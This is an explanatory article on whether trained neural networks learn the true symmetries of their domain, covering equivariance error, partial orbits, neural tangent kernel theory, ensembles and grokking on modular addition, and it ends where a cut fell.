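# Whether trained neural networks learn the real symmetries of their domain

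## Symmetries, and how to tell a learned one from an accident of the data

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some property of a thing unchanged. A photograph of a chair still shows a chair after someone turns it on its side, and a molecule has the same energy whichever way it points. Symmetries matter in machine learning because a system that respects one can apply what it learned from one example to every transformed version of that example. Engineers can build the symmetry into a neural network's structure, called an equivariant architecture, so that it holds whatever values the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) take. Or they can train an unconstrained model, which lacks that guarantee, by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the errors on a set of examples. The model then has to learn the symmetry from the examples. Engineers often help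 with data augmentation, which adds turned or otherwise transformed copies of the examples to the training set.

A network that answers correctly on rotated images may have learned the symmetry or just patterns that happen to hold in its training data. Telling these apart takes a little mathematics.

### A picture turned in steps of 45 degrees

A photograph of a chair can be rotated by any multiple of 45 degrees. Eight of these rotations are distinct, counting the one by zero degrees, and they form a group, which is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (Higgins, Racanière and Rezende, 2022) gives the conditions for a group. Applying one member after another gives a member again, the bracketing of three in a row makes no difference, one member changes nothing, and every member has an inverse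 that undoes it. Three 45-degree turns followed by six more leave the photograph where a single turn would. Combining these rotations is therefore the same as adding whole numbers and dropping multiples of eight, which is addition modulo 8. Mathematicians call this kind of group cyclic.

If x is the picture and g is a rotation, gx is the turned picture. The orbit of x is everything that the rotations can turn x into. For the chair that is eight pictures. A plus sign has an orbit of only two, since a quarter turn lays it back onto itself. A training set that contains some members of an orbit and lacks others holds a partial orbit, and a good deal of the evidence on learned symmetry concerns what networks do with the missing members. (On a pixel grid only the quarter turns are exact, because a 45-degree turn forces the software to blend neighbouring pixels. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025),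 in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, kept to 90-degree rotations for this reason when they worked with atoms on a cubic grid.)

Now write f for the function that a network computes. The function is invariant if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every picture x and every rotation g. A classifier that outputs "chair" for all eight views behaves this way on that orbit. Other outputs ought to change. If the network reports the direction in which the chair faces, as an arrow, then the arrow should turn along with the photograph. That is equivariance:

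f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x)

Here ρ(g) is a matrix that does to the output what g did to the input. For a rotation by an angle θ, its rows are (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) is the identity matrix, as Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) note in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. For example, when a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same (invariance) and the forces on its atoms rotate with it (equivariance).

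A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each member, so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Many representations split into smaller blocks that never mix. A block that can't be split further is an irreducible representation, or irrep, and for a cyclic group the irreps are waves. Suppose the network outputs its confidence that a picture shows a chair, and we write the eight confidences in a row in the order of the rotations. Starting from a photograph turned by one step shifts the row by one place, wrapping around at the end. Any row of eight numbers is the sum of a constant row, waves that rise and fall once, twice or three times around the orbit, and a row that alternates between plus and minus the same number. Each of the three waves has a cosine part and a sine part. A shift mixes these two parts through a 2-by-2 rotation matrix like the one above,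 but doesn't mix different frequencies.

The alternating row has no partner, because a sine of that frequency is zero at all eight points, and a shift only flips the row's sign. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) describes this exception. The total of five irreps matches the general count of n/2 + 1 for even n in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026). Their sizes, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1, sum to eight. An invariant output contains only the constant.

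### The true answer, the data and the network

People use "symmetry" loosely for a property of the true answer, the data or the trained network, and any of these can have a symmetry that the others lack. A domain symmetry is a transformation under which the true answer is invariant or equivariant, whether or not anyone has collected data that show it. A distribution symmetry concerns only how often inputs occur. *A method to challenge symmetries in data with self-supervised learning* (2021) defines it as a transformation that changes individual data points but leaves their distribution unchanged. If p(x) is the probability of input x, a rotation g must satisfy p(gx) = p(x).

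*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with baseballs, which appear in photographs at every angle, and coffee mugs, which mostly stand upright. An upside-down mug is still a mug, so mugs have the domain symmetry but not the distribution symmetry. The same happens in scientific data. Physics has no preferred direction, but Lawrence and colleagues trained a small network to tell the molecules of QM9, a standard chemistry dataset, from randomly rotated copies, and it was right 98.3% of the time. On a rotation-symmetric dataset, it could have done no better than 50%. The likely cause is the commercial program that generated the molecular shapes, which has an option to align them.

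A dataset can also have a symmetry that the task lacks. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of printed 6s and 9s, in a font where each is the other upside down. A half turn maps the set of images onto itself but makes every label wrong. Symmetries of a distribution are easy to find in general. *A method to challenge symmetries in data* points out that any continuous distribution becomes uniform in suitable coordinates, and every rearrangement of it then counts as a symmetry. Methods that learn symmetries from a distribution need a way around this problem.

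Digits also show how a half turn can be harmless for most of a dataset and wrong for part of it. A 0 stays a 0 and an 8 stays an 8, but a 6 becomes a 9, and a 4 becomes an upside-down 4. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call invariance to the half turn correct for the 0 and incorrect for the 6. They call it "extrinsic" for the 4 because upside-down 4s do not occur in the data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which sorts cases the same way, treats the true answer for such inputs as undefined. A reader can still name an upside-down 4, but only by using knowledge from outside the dataset.

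Wang and colleagues calculated how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is forced to respect a symmetry that the labels don't. An invariant classifier gives every member of an orbit the same label, so it misclassifies at least those members that don't have the orbit's most common label. With ten equally frequent digits, it must misclassify half of the 6s and 9s, or 10% of all digits. They then trained a network with built-in invariance to quarter turns and mirror flips on printed digits. It scored 92.5%, against 96.6% for an ordinary image network, and only 63% on the 6s and 76% on the 9s. The overall score is a little above the theoretical ceiling of 90%, probably because a turned 9 is not quite a 6 in some fonts. The loss was much smaller on handwritten digits, where the network scored 93.7% on the 6s and 95.3% on the 9s.

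Lawrence and colleagues regard 6 and 9 as distinct shapes that merely look alike, so they think the half turn breaks no domain symmetry and the problem is the lopsided data. That view is reasonable for careful handwriting, but not for a font in which the two shapes coincide, because nothing in the rotated image could then distinguish a 6 from a 9. Either way, a network that learned from 0s and 8s to ignore half turns, and also ignored them when they turn a 6 into a 9, would have a spurious invariance, meaning that it ignores a change that alters the correct answer.

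### Measuring the symmetry of a trained network

A network's own symmetry is a matter of degree, and the usual measure is the equivariance error. The recipe of Shen and colleagues starts from a single input x. Transform the input by g, run the network, and transform the output back with the inverse of ρ(g), so that all outputs sit in a common position. Do this for every g and take the mean, μ(x). The error is the spread around that mean:

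E(x) = average over g of ‖ρ(g)⁻¹f(gx) − μ(x)‖²

It is zero for every x exactly when the network is equivariant. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) takes the square root, which gives a standard deviation over the orbit. A continuous group has infinitely many rotations, but a sample is enough. Shen and colleagues got a stable estimate for molecules from five to ten random rotations.

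Suppose a network gives seven of the eight chair views a confidence of 0.9 and the eighth a confidence of 0.1. Confidence should be invariant, so the outputs don't need to be transformed back. Their mean is 0.8. The squared difference from the mean is 0.01 for each of the first seven outputs and 0.49 for the eighth, which adds up to 0.56. Dividing by eight gives an equivariance error of 0.07, or about 0.26 after taking the square root.

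The same 0.07 can also be divided among the waves, with 0.02 in each of the frequencies one, two and three and 0.01 in the alternating row. Domina and colleagues use this sort of breakdown to find which irreps make up a network's errors. They apply it to the network's features, its internal activations, as well as its outputs.

The equivariance error is also part of the ordinary training error. If the correct confidence is 1, the mean squared error over the eight views is 0.11. A network that answered 0.8 every time would have an error of 0.04. The remaining 0.07 is the equivariance error, so broken symmetry accounts for about 64% of the loss. Shen and colleagues prove that squared error always splits this way when the data and the loss share the symmetry.

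A small equivariance error doesn't by itself show that a network has learned a real symmetry. A network that outputs the same number for every picture has an error of zero. Domina and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they trained a network to predict the stress in materials. Its early predictions were close to zero, and so trivially symmetric, and the equivariance error rose once learning began. A network can also score well on a spurious invariance, one that the domain doesn't have. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy as well, and to test for the right symmetry group.

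Gruver and colleagues use a narrower measure, the rate at which the back-transformed output changes as the picture begins to rotate. Their method suits continuous transformations and lets them trace the error to individual layers of the network, but in practice it is only a proxy for how the network behaves under large rotations.

### Seven views out of eight

Suppose further that the eighth view of the chair is not in the training set. Then the training examples contain no evidence against the network just described. A function that outputs "chair" for all eight views has the same training error as one that outputs "chair" for seven and "table" for the eighth.

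If a thousand objects each lack one view and there are ten possible labels, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill the gaps, and only one is right. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied a smaller case in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using yes-or-no functions of seven binary digits. They trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

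Something other than fit to the examples has to narrow the set of candidate functions. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes a restriction, which removes functions from consideration, from a preference, which ranks the ones that remain.

An equivariant architecture restricts the functions a network can represent. The simplest way to build one is to run any network on all eight rotations of the input and average the results. Rotating the input only reorders the terms of the average, so the output cannot change. For the network above, the average is 0.8 for every view, including the missing one. The seven views now determine the output for the eighth, but only because the engineer decided beforehand that rotation is irrelevant. That decision is wrong for a 6, which becomes a 9 when turned upside down.

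A preference for simple functions might lead a network to learn a symmetry that nobody specified. Mingard and colleagues found that a network with random weights is exponentially more likely to compute a function with a short description than one with a long description. When they weakened this bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, the trained networks did markedly worse on simple targets.

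Whether it favours the true symmetry is less clear. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems tie good generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, whereas the newer accounts rely on the simplicity of the single function the network learns, for which no comparable theorem exists. Expecting the simple function to be right is therefore a substantive assumption about the domain. "Half turns never matter" is a simple rule, but it is false for digits. Simplicity for a network also depends on how its weights encode functions, so "chair in all eight views" may be the shorter description in English without being the simpler function for the network.

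The remaining candidate is data on other objects, seen in all their poses. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare this to a child who handles toys from every side but sees heavy furniture from only a few. If every toy keeps its identity when turned, the furniture probably does too. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that furniture behaves like toys when turned. The same kind of assumption fails for digits, because a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, even though 0s and 8s keep their identity.

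Networks also do not reliably extend a symmetry to cases missing from their training data. *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021) reports that invariance spreads from objects seen in all orientations to objects seen in only some, for views that look like flat rotations of familiar ones. But Perin and Deny trained networks on digits in eight rotations, leaving out one rotation of one digit, and found that the networks mostly failed on the missing pose.

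### Four tests

Researchers have used four kinds of test to decide whether a network has learned a symmetry, and passing some is much stronger evidence than passing others.

The weakest test is accuracy on new examples from the training distribution. If the training set covers whole orbits, a pass shows that the network handles new objects in every pose, but it may have learned each pose separately. If the training set overrepresents some poses, a pass shows even less. Lawrence and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits, and it scored 98.8% on upright test digits but 40.7% after they rotated the test digits at random.

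A more demanding test uses the missing members of partial orbits. The network has been trained on the rotation with other objects and on this object in other poses, but never on the two together. Memorizing individual poses no longer helps, but resemblance still can. If the training set has the chair at 44 and 46 degrees, the view at 45 looks almost the same, and a network can get it right without having learned anything about rotation. A pass is therefore stronger evidence of a learned symmetry when the gaps between the training poses are wide.

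Researchers can also measure the symmetry on inputs unlike the training data, since this does not require correct labels. For example, they can show pictures of clothing to a network trained only on digits, rotate the pictures, and check whether its outputs stay the same, even if those outputs are meaningless. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, designed measures that separate invariance from accuracy, partly to study how far learned invariance extends to unfamiliar data.

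Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, blended digit pictures step by step into clothing pictures. The invariance that a network had learned from augmented data deteriorated quickly, even after a slight shift, while a network with built-in invariance kept it throughout, as its design guarantees. The learned invariance was tied to the kind of picture the network had seen, and a low equivariance error on digits would not have revealed this.

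The most thorough test is to inspect the network's internal computation. Moskalev and colleagues made a modest attempt at this by mapping the pixels that most influenced each answer. The network trained on augmented digits was right 94.0% of the time, almost as often as the network with the symmetry built in (94.6%). Yet when they rotated the trained network's maps back to a common position, the maps for different rotations of the same digit had an average similarity of only 0.17, where 1 is full agreement. The network was using different evidence in each pose to reach the same answer. This may not be a failure to learn the symmetry, since nearly all the answers were correct for the four rotations in the experiment, and training did not push the network to compute them any other way. But when a network has separate machinery for each pose, there is little reason to expect a correct answer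 on a pose or object that the machinery was not fitted to.

Inspection can go much further than pixel maps when the network is small. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine the elements of a group and recovered the matrices of particular irreducible representations from the activations. They then deleted the parts of the computation that their account treated as noise, and the network performed as well as before or better. An account that survives such deletions supports predictions about untested inputs, which no list of correct answers can do. Nobody has such a complete account of a large network, so most of the evidence about large networks comes from the weaker tests.

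## What theory predicts about learning symmetries from examples

Theorists can calculate exactly what training will produce in an idealized network with infinitely wide layers. Training such a network amounts to a classical method called kernel regression, and a short formula gives the network's answer for a pose missing from the training data. Perin and Deny used this approach to study partial orbits, and concluded that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't built into their architecture. Other theorems seem to conflict with this conclusion but are compatible with it. They show that networks trained on complete orbits become equivariant on average, even for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

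### Digits with one pose missing

Perin and Deny ran their partial-orbit test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When they left out the upright 5s, for example, the training set contained 5s at the other seven angles and the other nine digits at all eight angles. They used this set to train a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer; a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image; and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and compares them. They repeated the experiment with each of the ten digits as the incomplete one.

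All three networks did about as well on new images in familiar poses as on their training images, but their accuracy was considerably lower on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) did not help, although networks trained on arithmetic sometimes begin to generalize long after they have fitted their examples. Using finer rotations, and so more angles in the orbit, gradually raised accuracy on the missing pose until the networks succeeded.

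The task is difficult because no upright image in the training set has the label 5, so a network can fit the data perfectly by treating an upright pose as evidence against a 5. The main evidence that an upright 5 is still a 5 is that the other nine digits keep their labels at every angle.

### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose gradient descent takes one small step to raise a network's output on a training image x′. The step changes the weights, so it also changes the output on every other image. For an image x, the change is proportional to

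Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how strongly the output on x responds to each weight. This is the neural tangent kernel. It treats two images as similar if training on one moves the answer on the other. In an ordinary network the kernel changes as the weights move. The wider the layers, the less each weight has to move to fit the data, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel keeps its starting value throughout training. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, review the derivation. With a fixed kernel and a squared-error loss, the fully trained network's output, averaged over random starting weights, is that of kernel regression. The prediction for x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images, with the weights chosen so that the sum reproduces every training label. Since the architecture fixes the kernel, the data cannot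 change which images count as similar.

### The error on a missing pose

A dataset contains N poses of one digit, labelled +1, and N poses of another, labelled −1. The Gram matrix K holds the similarities between all 2N images, and y is the list of their labels. Kernel regression predicts the label of a left-out image i from the remaining images, giving the prediction ŷ.

If image i rejoined the training set with ŷ as its label, the existing fit would already be perfect, and the new image would get a weight of zero. The weights that fit any list of labels are K⁻¹ times that list. The list here is y with its i-th entry lowered by the error e = yᵢ − ŷ. Setting the i-th weight to zero gives

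(K⁻¹y)ᵢ − e(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ = 0, and so e = (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

This leave-one-out formula holds for any kernel. It becomes much simpler if the two digits alternate around a circle and the similarity of two images depends only on how many places apart they are. Each row of K is then the row above it shifted by one place, so we can again use the waves that described the eight views of the chair. Multiplying K by a wave of frequency k gives the same wave scaled by a number λₖ (an eigenvalue), which is the strength of that frequency in a row of similarities.

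The labels +1, −1, +1, −1 are themselves the fastest possible wave, with frequency N, so K⁻¹y is simply y/λ_N. The diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are all equal, and their common value is the mean of 1/λₖ over all 2N frequencies. For a missing image with the label +1, the error is therefore

e = (1/λ_N) / mean(1/λₖ)

Perin and Deny call this the spectral error. They derive it geometrically and extend it to every finite group, using irreducible representations instead of waves. The prediction is 1 − e, where e is the spectral error, so a classifier that uses its sign labels the image correctly whenever e is below 1.

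The smallest useful case has two poses per digit. The first row of K is then (1, b, c, b), where b is the missing image's similarity to each view of the other digit and c is its similarity to the remaining view of its own digit. The eigenvalues are λ₀ = 1 + 2b + c, λ₁ = λ₃ = 1 − c, and λ₂ = 1 − 2b + c. The labels correspond to λ₂.

| First row of K | λ₀, λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ | Inverses | Mean inverse | Error | Prediction (truth: +1) |
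|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6 | 2.5, 0.7, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.40, 1.43, 10, 1.43 | 3.31 | 3.02 | −2.02 |
| 1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 2.0, 0.4, 1.2, 0.4 | 0.50, 2.50, 0.83, 2.50 | 1.58 | 0.53 | +0.47 |

With similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, the missing view looks more like the wrong digit than like the same digit in its other pose. This happens with real digits, since an upside-down 4 can share more pixels with a 6 than with an upright 4. The regression outputs −2.02, which has the wrong sign. With similarities of 0.2 and 0.6, the missing view looks more like its own digit, and the regression outputs 0.47, which is weak but has the right sign.

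### Why success is interpolation

According to the formula, success requires well-separated digits and dense orbits. Consistent differences between the digits make λ_N large and the numerator small. When orbits are dense, neighbouring views are nearly identical, so similarity changes slowly around the circle. Some of the waves then have almost no strength, and their inverses make the denominator large.

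A small calculation shows the effect of density. Two views separated by an angle θ have a similarity of exp((cos θ − 1)/2), multiplied by 0.8 if they show different digits. With two evenly spaced poses per digit, and the other digit's views halfway between them, the error is about 1.6 and the answer is wrong. With four poses per digit, the error is about 0.5 and the answer is right, although the kernel and the separation of the digits are unchanged.

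Because real digits do not alternate neatly around a circle, Perin and Deny averaged the entries of the kernel so that each row was a shifted copy of the one before. They acknowledge that nothing justifies this step in advance, but the formula still tracked the exact error of infinitely wide fully connected networks across random pairs of digits. The two quantities in the formula also corresponded to visible features of the images. The eigenvalue λ_N rose with the distance between the average images of the two orbits. The mean inverse rose as the views of a digit got closer to their average, with the extreme case being a perfectly round 0, which rotation does not change.

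A correct answer under these conditions does not show that the network has learned anything about rotation. The network fills in the missing pose from its neighbours. Its prediction is a weighted sum of similarities, so the other digits can affect it only by resembling the missing view or one of the images near it. The fact that those digits keep their labels at every angle has no separate effect. Perin and Deny tested this with all ten digits. Their calculation compares the missing view with the orbit of one other image at a time, so it leaves out any rule the orbits share. It still reproduced, at least roughly, how a trained network's accuracy rose with the number of angles. If the network had discovered the rule at some point, accuracy should have jumped, but it did not.

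Building a symmetry into the architecture can change this. Some convolutional networks average their filter outputs over the whole image (global average pooling), so the result is the same wherever the digit sits. If the poses are shifts instead of rotations, all views of a digit are then identical under the kernel. In the four-image example, this means c = 1, so the eigenvalue 1 − c is zero, the mean inverse is infinite, and the error vanishes.

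The same pooling network also did very well on rotations, although its design does not guarantee this. Perin and Deny cannot fully explain the result. They suspect that the filters pick up local structure shared by rotated copies of a digit. When they used filters that did not overlap, the network failed on some pairs of digits. Their conclusion is best read narrowly, because a network can generalize over a symmetry that nobody built in if its architecture happens to make the transformed images similar.

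### Ensembles trained on complete orbits

Gerken and Kessel proved that an infinitely wide deep ensemble is exactly equivariant when trained with full data augmentation, meaning that the training set contains every member of every orbit. A deep ensemble is a set of networks that share an architecture and training data but start from different random weights, and whose outputs are averaged. The equivariance holds at every moment of training and for every input, including inputs unrelated to the training data.

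For a fully connected network and an invariant label, the proof is short. Let X be the list of training images. After training, the average output is

f̄(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y

The random starting weights have no preferred direction, so rotating both images leaves their similarity unchanged, and Θ(gx, X) equals Θ(x, g⁻¹X). If the training set contains complete orbits, g⁻¹X is X in a different order. This reordering leaves the table Θ(X, X) unchanged because rotation preserves all pairwise similarities, and it leaves the labels unchanged because a rotated image keeps its label. The reordering therefore cancels, and f̄(gx) = f̄(x). The argument does not require x to resemble the training images.

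The equation for f̄ is the same kernel regression that Perin and Deny analyse. Their formula also describes the average of an infinite ensemble, so averaging alone does not produce the symmetry when the training data include only part of an orbit. If the upright 5s are removed from X, the rotated list g⁻¹X lacks the 5s in some other pose, so it is no longer a reordering of X and the proof fails. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) cites Perin and Deny's result as a difficulty for data augmentation, which is slightly misleading, because full augmentation would supply the pose missing from their networks' training data.

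Real ensembles are finite, and Gerken and Kessel measured how much this matters. They trained networks to predict the energy of a 5-by-5 grid of magnetic spins. Rotating the grid by a quarter turn doesn't change its energy, and the training data included all four rotations of every example. They then tested the networks on random values far outside the training range. The average prediction of a large ensemble varied across the four rotations of an input by about 0.8% of a typical energy, compared with 82% for individual networks.

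They also trained convolutional networks on rotated pictures of clothing, tested them on digits, and counted how many views of each digit got the same label as the unrotated one. With quarter turns, an ensemble of 100 networks averaged 3.85 out of 4, against 3.41 for augmentation without an ensemble. With sixteen rotations, the averages were 15.24 and 12.77. An equivariant network, which has rotation symmetry built in, averaged 15.08. It fell short of 16 because rotating by small angles blurs the pixels. The ensemble was therefore as consistent as the equivariant network on digits, which neither had been trained on.

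Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, showed that ensembles can learn equivariance from augmented data without infinitely wide networks. In their argument, every transformation of the input has a matching transformation of the weights. A network with the transformed weights treats the transformed image as the original network treated the untransformed one. If both networks are equally likely at the start, and the augmented data favour neither, then training keeps them equally likely, and the average network output over all starting weights stays equivariant. The theorem covers networks of any width, random augmentation in small batches, and continuous rotations as well as finite groups.

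The theory requires an architecture that is not biased against the symmetry. For rotations, for example, rotating a permitted filter must produce another permitted filter. Nordenfors and Flinth tested this with ensembles of 1,000 small networks trained on randomly rotated digits. On photographs of animals and vehicles, ensembles with symmetric filters gave the same label to an average of 3.89 of four rotated views, compared with 3.66 for ensembles with asymmetric filters and ordinary starting weights. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the ensembles with asymmetric filters were closer to invariance than it can explain.

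### What an average says about one network

An ensemble can be perfectly invariant even if none of its members is. Suppose half the networks are 90% confident that a picture shows a chair when it is upright and 10% confident when it is upside down, while the other half are the reverse. The average confidence is 50% for both views, which is invariant but useless. Before training, the average output of an infinitely wide ensemble is zero for every input, which satisfies the theorem trivially.

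Most deployed systems are single networks, for which augmentation gives a weaker guarantee. *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) compares gradient descent on fully augmented data with gradient descent inside an equivariant architecture. Under mild conditions on the architecture, both methods have the same symmetric resting points, meaning settings of the weights where every layer respects the symmetry and training can come to rest. Every such point that is stable under augmentation is also stable in the equivariant architecture, but some are stable only in the equivariant architecture. An ordinary network trained on augmented data may therefore stay at a symmetric resting point only if it starts there exactly and nothing disturbs it, since a small numerical error can push it away.

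An earlier version of the paper describes experiments in which ordinary networks started with exactly symmetric weights and were trained 30 times on each of three tasks: classifying graphs, classifying shifted digits, and marking the outlines of rotated shapes. The networks trained with augmentation consistently drifted away from symmetry, which shows that augmentation doesn't hold an individual network to the symmetry even when it starts with it. In the first two tasks, the drift was several orders of magnitude smaller than without augmentation. Augmentation made much less difference on the rotated shapes, although the drift there was small compared with the total movement of the weights. Drift was measured as distance between weights rather than error on images, so it does not show how unequally the networks treated different poses.

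### Networks that learn their features

One objection to Perin and Deny's theory is that it leaves out feature learning. A real network's kernel changes during training, which might make rotated copies of an object more similar to each other. Perin and Deny cite evidence from earlier research that the kernel of ordinary networks shifts quickly in the first few epochs, in a direction that suits the task.

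Perin and Deny answer with experiments on networks of ordinary width. When they trained a small fully connected network on pairs of digits, its errors on the missing pose broadly followed the formula. The ten-digit comparison also used a trained network, with 13 original images per digit. The three networks that failed in the first experiment were all free to learn features. These results are good evidence that the fixed-kernel account describes what happens on rotated digits, but weaker evidence about feature learning in general. Agreement with the formula does not show how much the features changed, and a network may be able to fit handwritten digits without changing its features much. Perin and Deny accept that other starting weights, deeper networks or richer datasets could give a different result.

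The result is different in arithmetic. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) used an algorithm that alternates between kernel regression and an update to the kernel. The update measures which directions in the input most affect the current predictions and stretches the kernel along them. The task was to add two numbers modulo 61. Its symmetries include swapping the two numbers, and raising one while lowering the other by the same amount, which leaves the sum unchanged. All 61 pairs with a given sum therefore form a single orbit. The algorithm trained on a random half of the addition table, which contained only part of each orbit, and got every remaining pair right. Its learned kernel contained the matrices of the symmetry transformations.

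A method that adapts its kernel can therefore recover a symmetry from partial orbits, but which symmetry it recovers depends on which examples happen to be in the training set. Tomàs and colleagues trained the algorithm on the whole table except for the 61 pairs in which both numbers are the same. Every remaining pair then appeared together with its swapped version. The algorithm learned only the swap, which is a real symmetry of addition but doesn't help with a pair like (7, 7), because swapping leaves it unchanged. It got 0% of the missing pairs right. When the researchers removed one more example at random, leaving a single pair without its swapped version, accuracy rose to 98%. Removing examples together with their swapped versions made no difference. With another kernel, accuracy rose more gradually, reaching 62% after they removed 100 random examples and 91% after 200.

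It is unclear how much of this applies to images. The algorithm is not a neural network, and the symmetries in modular addition link every pair of inputs that have the same answer, whereas no rotation turns one person's handwritten 5 into another's. Tomàs and colleagues suggest that this difference may help explain why some models struggle to learn symmetries in Perin and Deny's experiment. Image classifiers also often fail to carry an invariance over from common classes to rare ones when trained on classes of very uneven size.

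*Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (2026) includes feature learning directly in the theory. It finds that exploiting a symmetry group with r members cuts the number of examples gradient descent needs to discover a relevant feature by a factor of r. This result applies to learners that are given the symmetry through their architecture or augmentation, and doesn't cover networks that have to work it out for themselves.

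Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, report the most encouraging results for ordinary networks. They trained small transformers to recognize objects such as furniture from points on their surfaces, applying small rotations, shifts or changes of scale in training and larger ones in testing. The networks remained largely invariant to transformations beyond the training range. Changes of scale were the easiest and shifts the hardest. In related experiments, combinations of these transformations took more augmentation to learn, and transformations that distort angles, such as shearing, took far more still.

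The reason seems to lie in the architecture. A transformer computes how strongly each point should influence another by multiplying their coordinates together in a learned combination. One simple setting of the weights turns this into the ordinary dot product, which no rotation or reflection can change, so the network could obtain an invariant quantity just by learning that setting. After Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained the network on 16 rotated copies of each object, rotating new objects barely changed the pattern of influence between points. Angle-distorting transformations don't preserve dot products, which is consistent with their being hard to learn. The experiment also differs from Perin and Deny's because every class had augmented examples, so it shows that an invariance can extend to larger transformations, but not that it can transfer from one class to another.

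*Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators* (2026) applies the idea behind the neural tangent kernel to trained networks. The networks predict fluid motion, which follows the same laws under quarter turns and mirror flips. They had low error on ordinary test data but failed on turned and flipped versions of it. The study examined whether a training step on one flow also improves the prediction for its transformed copies. The networks generalized where the improvement carried over and failed elsewhere. For the fluid data, the improvement did not carry over coherently across all eight transformations, and the training steps reinforced directional biases already in the data.

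## Experiments on modular addition

Modular addition tests whether a network can complete partial orbits without help from similarities between inputs. The task is to predict a + b modulo n, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. For example, when n = 12, as on a clock, 8 + 6 = 2. The answers fill an n × n table. Researchers train a network on some of the cells and test it on the rest.

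Adding s to a adds s to the answer. This symmetry is an equivariance under a cyclic group, the same kind of group as the eight rotations of the chair. It makes each row of the table a copy of the row above, shifted by one place.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave each number an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 follows 4. Because any two symbols are equally different, a network can't infer the answer for a missing pair from neighbouring pairs, as it can infer a missing rotation of a digit from slightly different rotations. It has to learn how the numbers are related from the sums in which they appear, so correct answers on held-out pairs are good evidence of learned structure.

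*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that adds its two inputs together at the start, so it gives the same output for (3, 5) and (5, 3). After memorizing its training pairs, the network also got their swapped versions right, but it failed completely on pairs that were not in the training set in either order.

### Memorization first, generalization later

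Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a task closely related to modular addition, using half of all possible pairs. It fitted the training pairs almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. They called this delayed generalization "grokking".

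Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied what happens inside such networks during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs modulo 113. It had memorized the training pairs by about epoch 1,400. For the next 8,000 epochs the test error barely changed, but the network was gradually building the method it would finally use. The researchers could see this because deleting that method's components from the outputs harmed the answers on the training pairs more and more. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 the network lost its memorized answers, and the test error suddenly fell.

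Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. A general method fits the training pairs with smaller weights than a memorized list does, so weight decay favours it. Their networks never grokked without weight decay, except in some runs where the researchers randomly switched off neurons during training. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run.

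Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, connect the delay to the neural tangent kernel. In their experiments the kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training pairs, and then it changed drastically. They also proved that a learner with a fixed kernel that treats all symbols alike can't generalize well unless it sees at least a constant fraction of the table, however large the table is. A network that changes its features can manage with a shrinking share. On this account, grokking is the belated start of feature learning. When Mohamadi and colleagues started training from smaller weights, the delay shrank and eventually disappeared. (Perin and Deny saw no such late improvement on rotated digits.)

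### How much of the table a network must see

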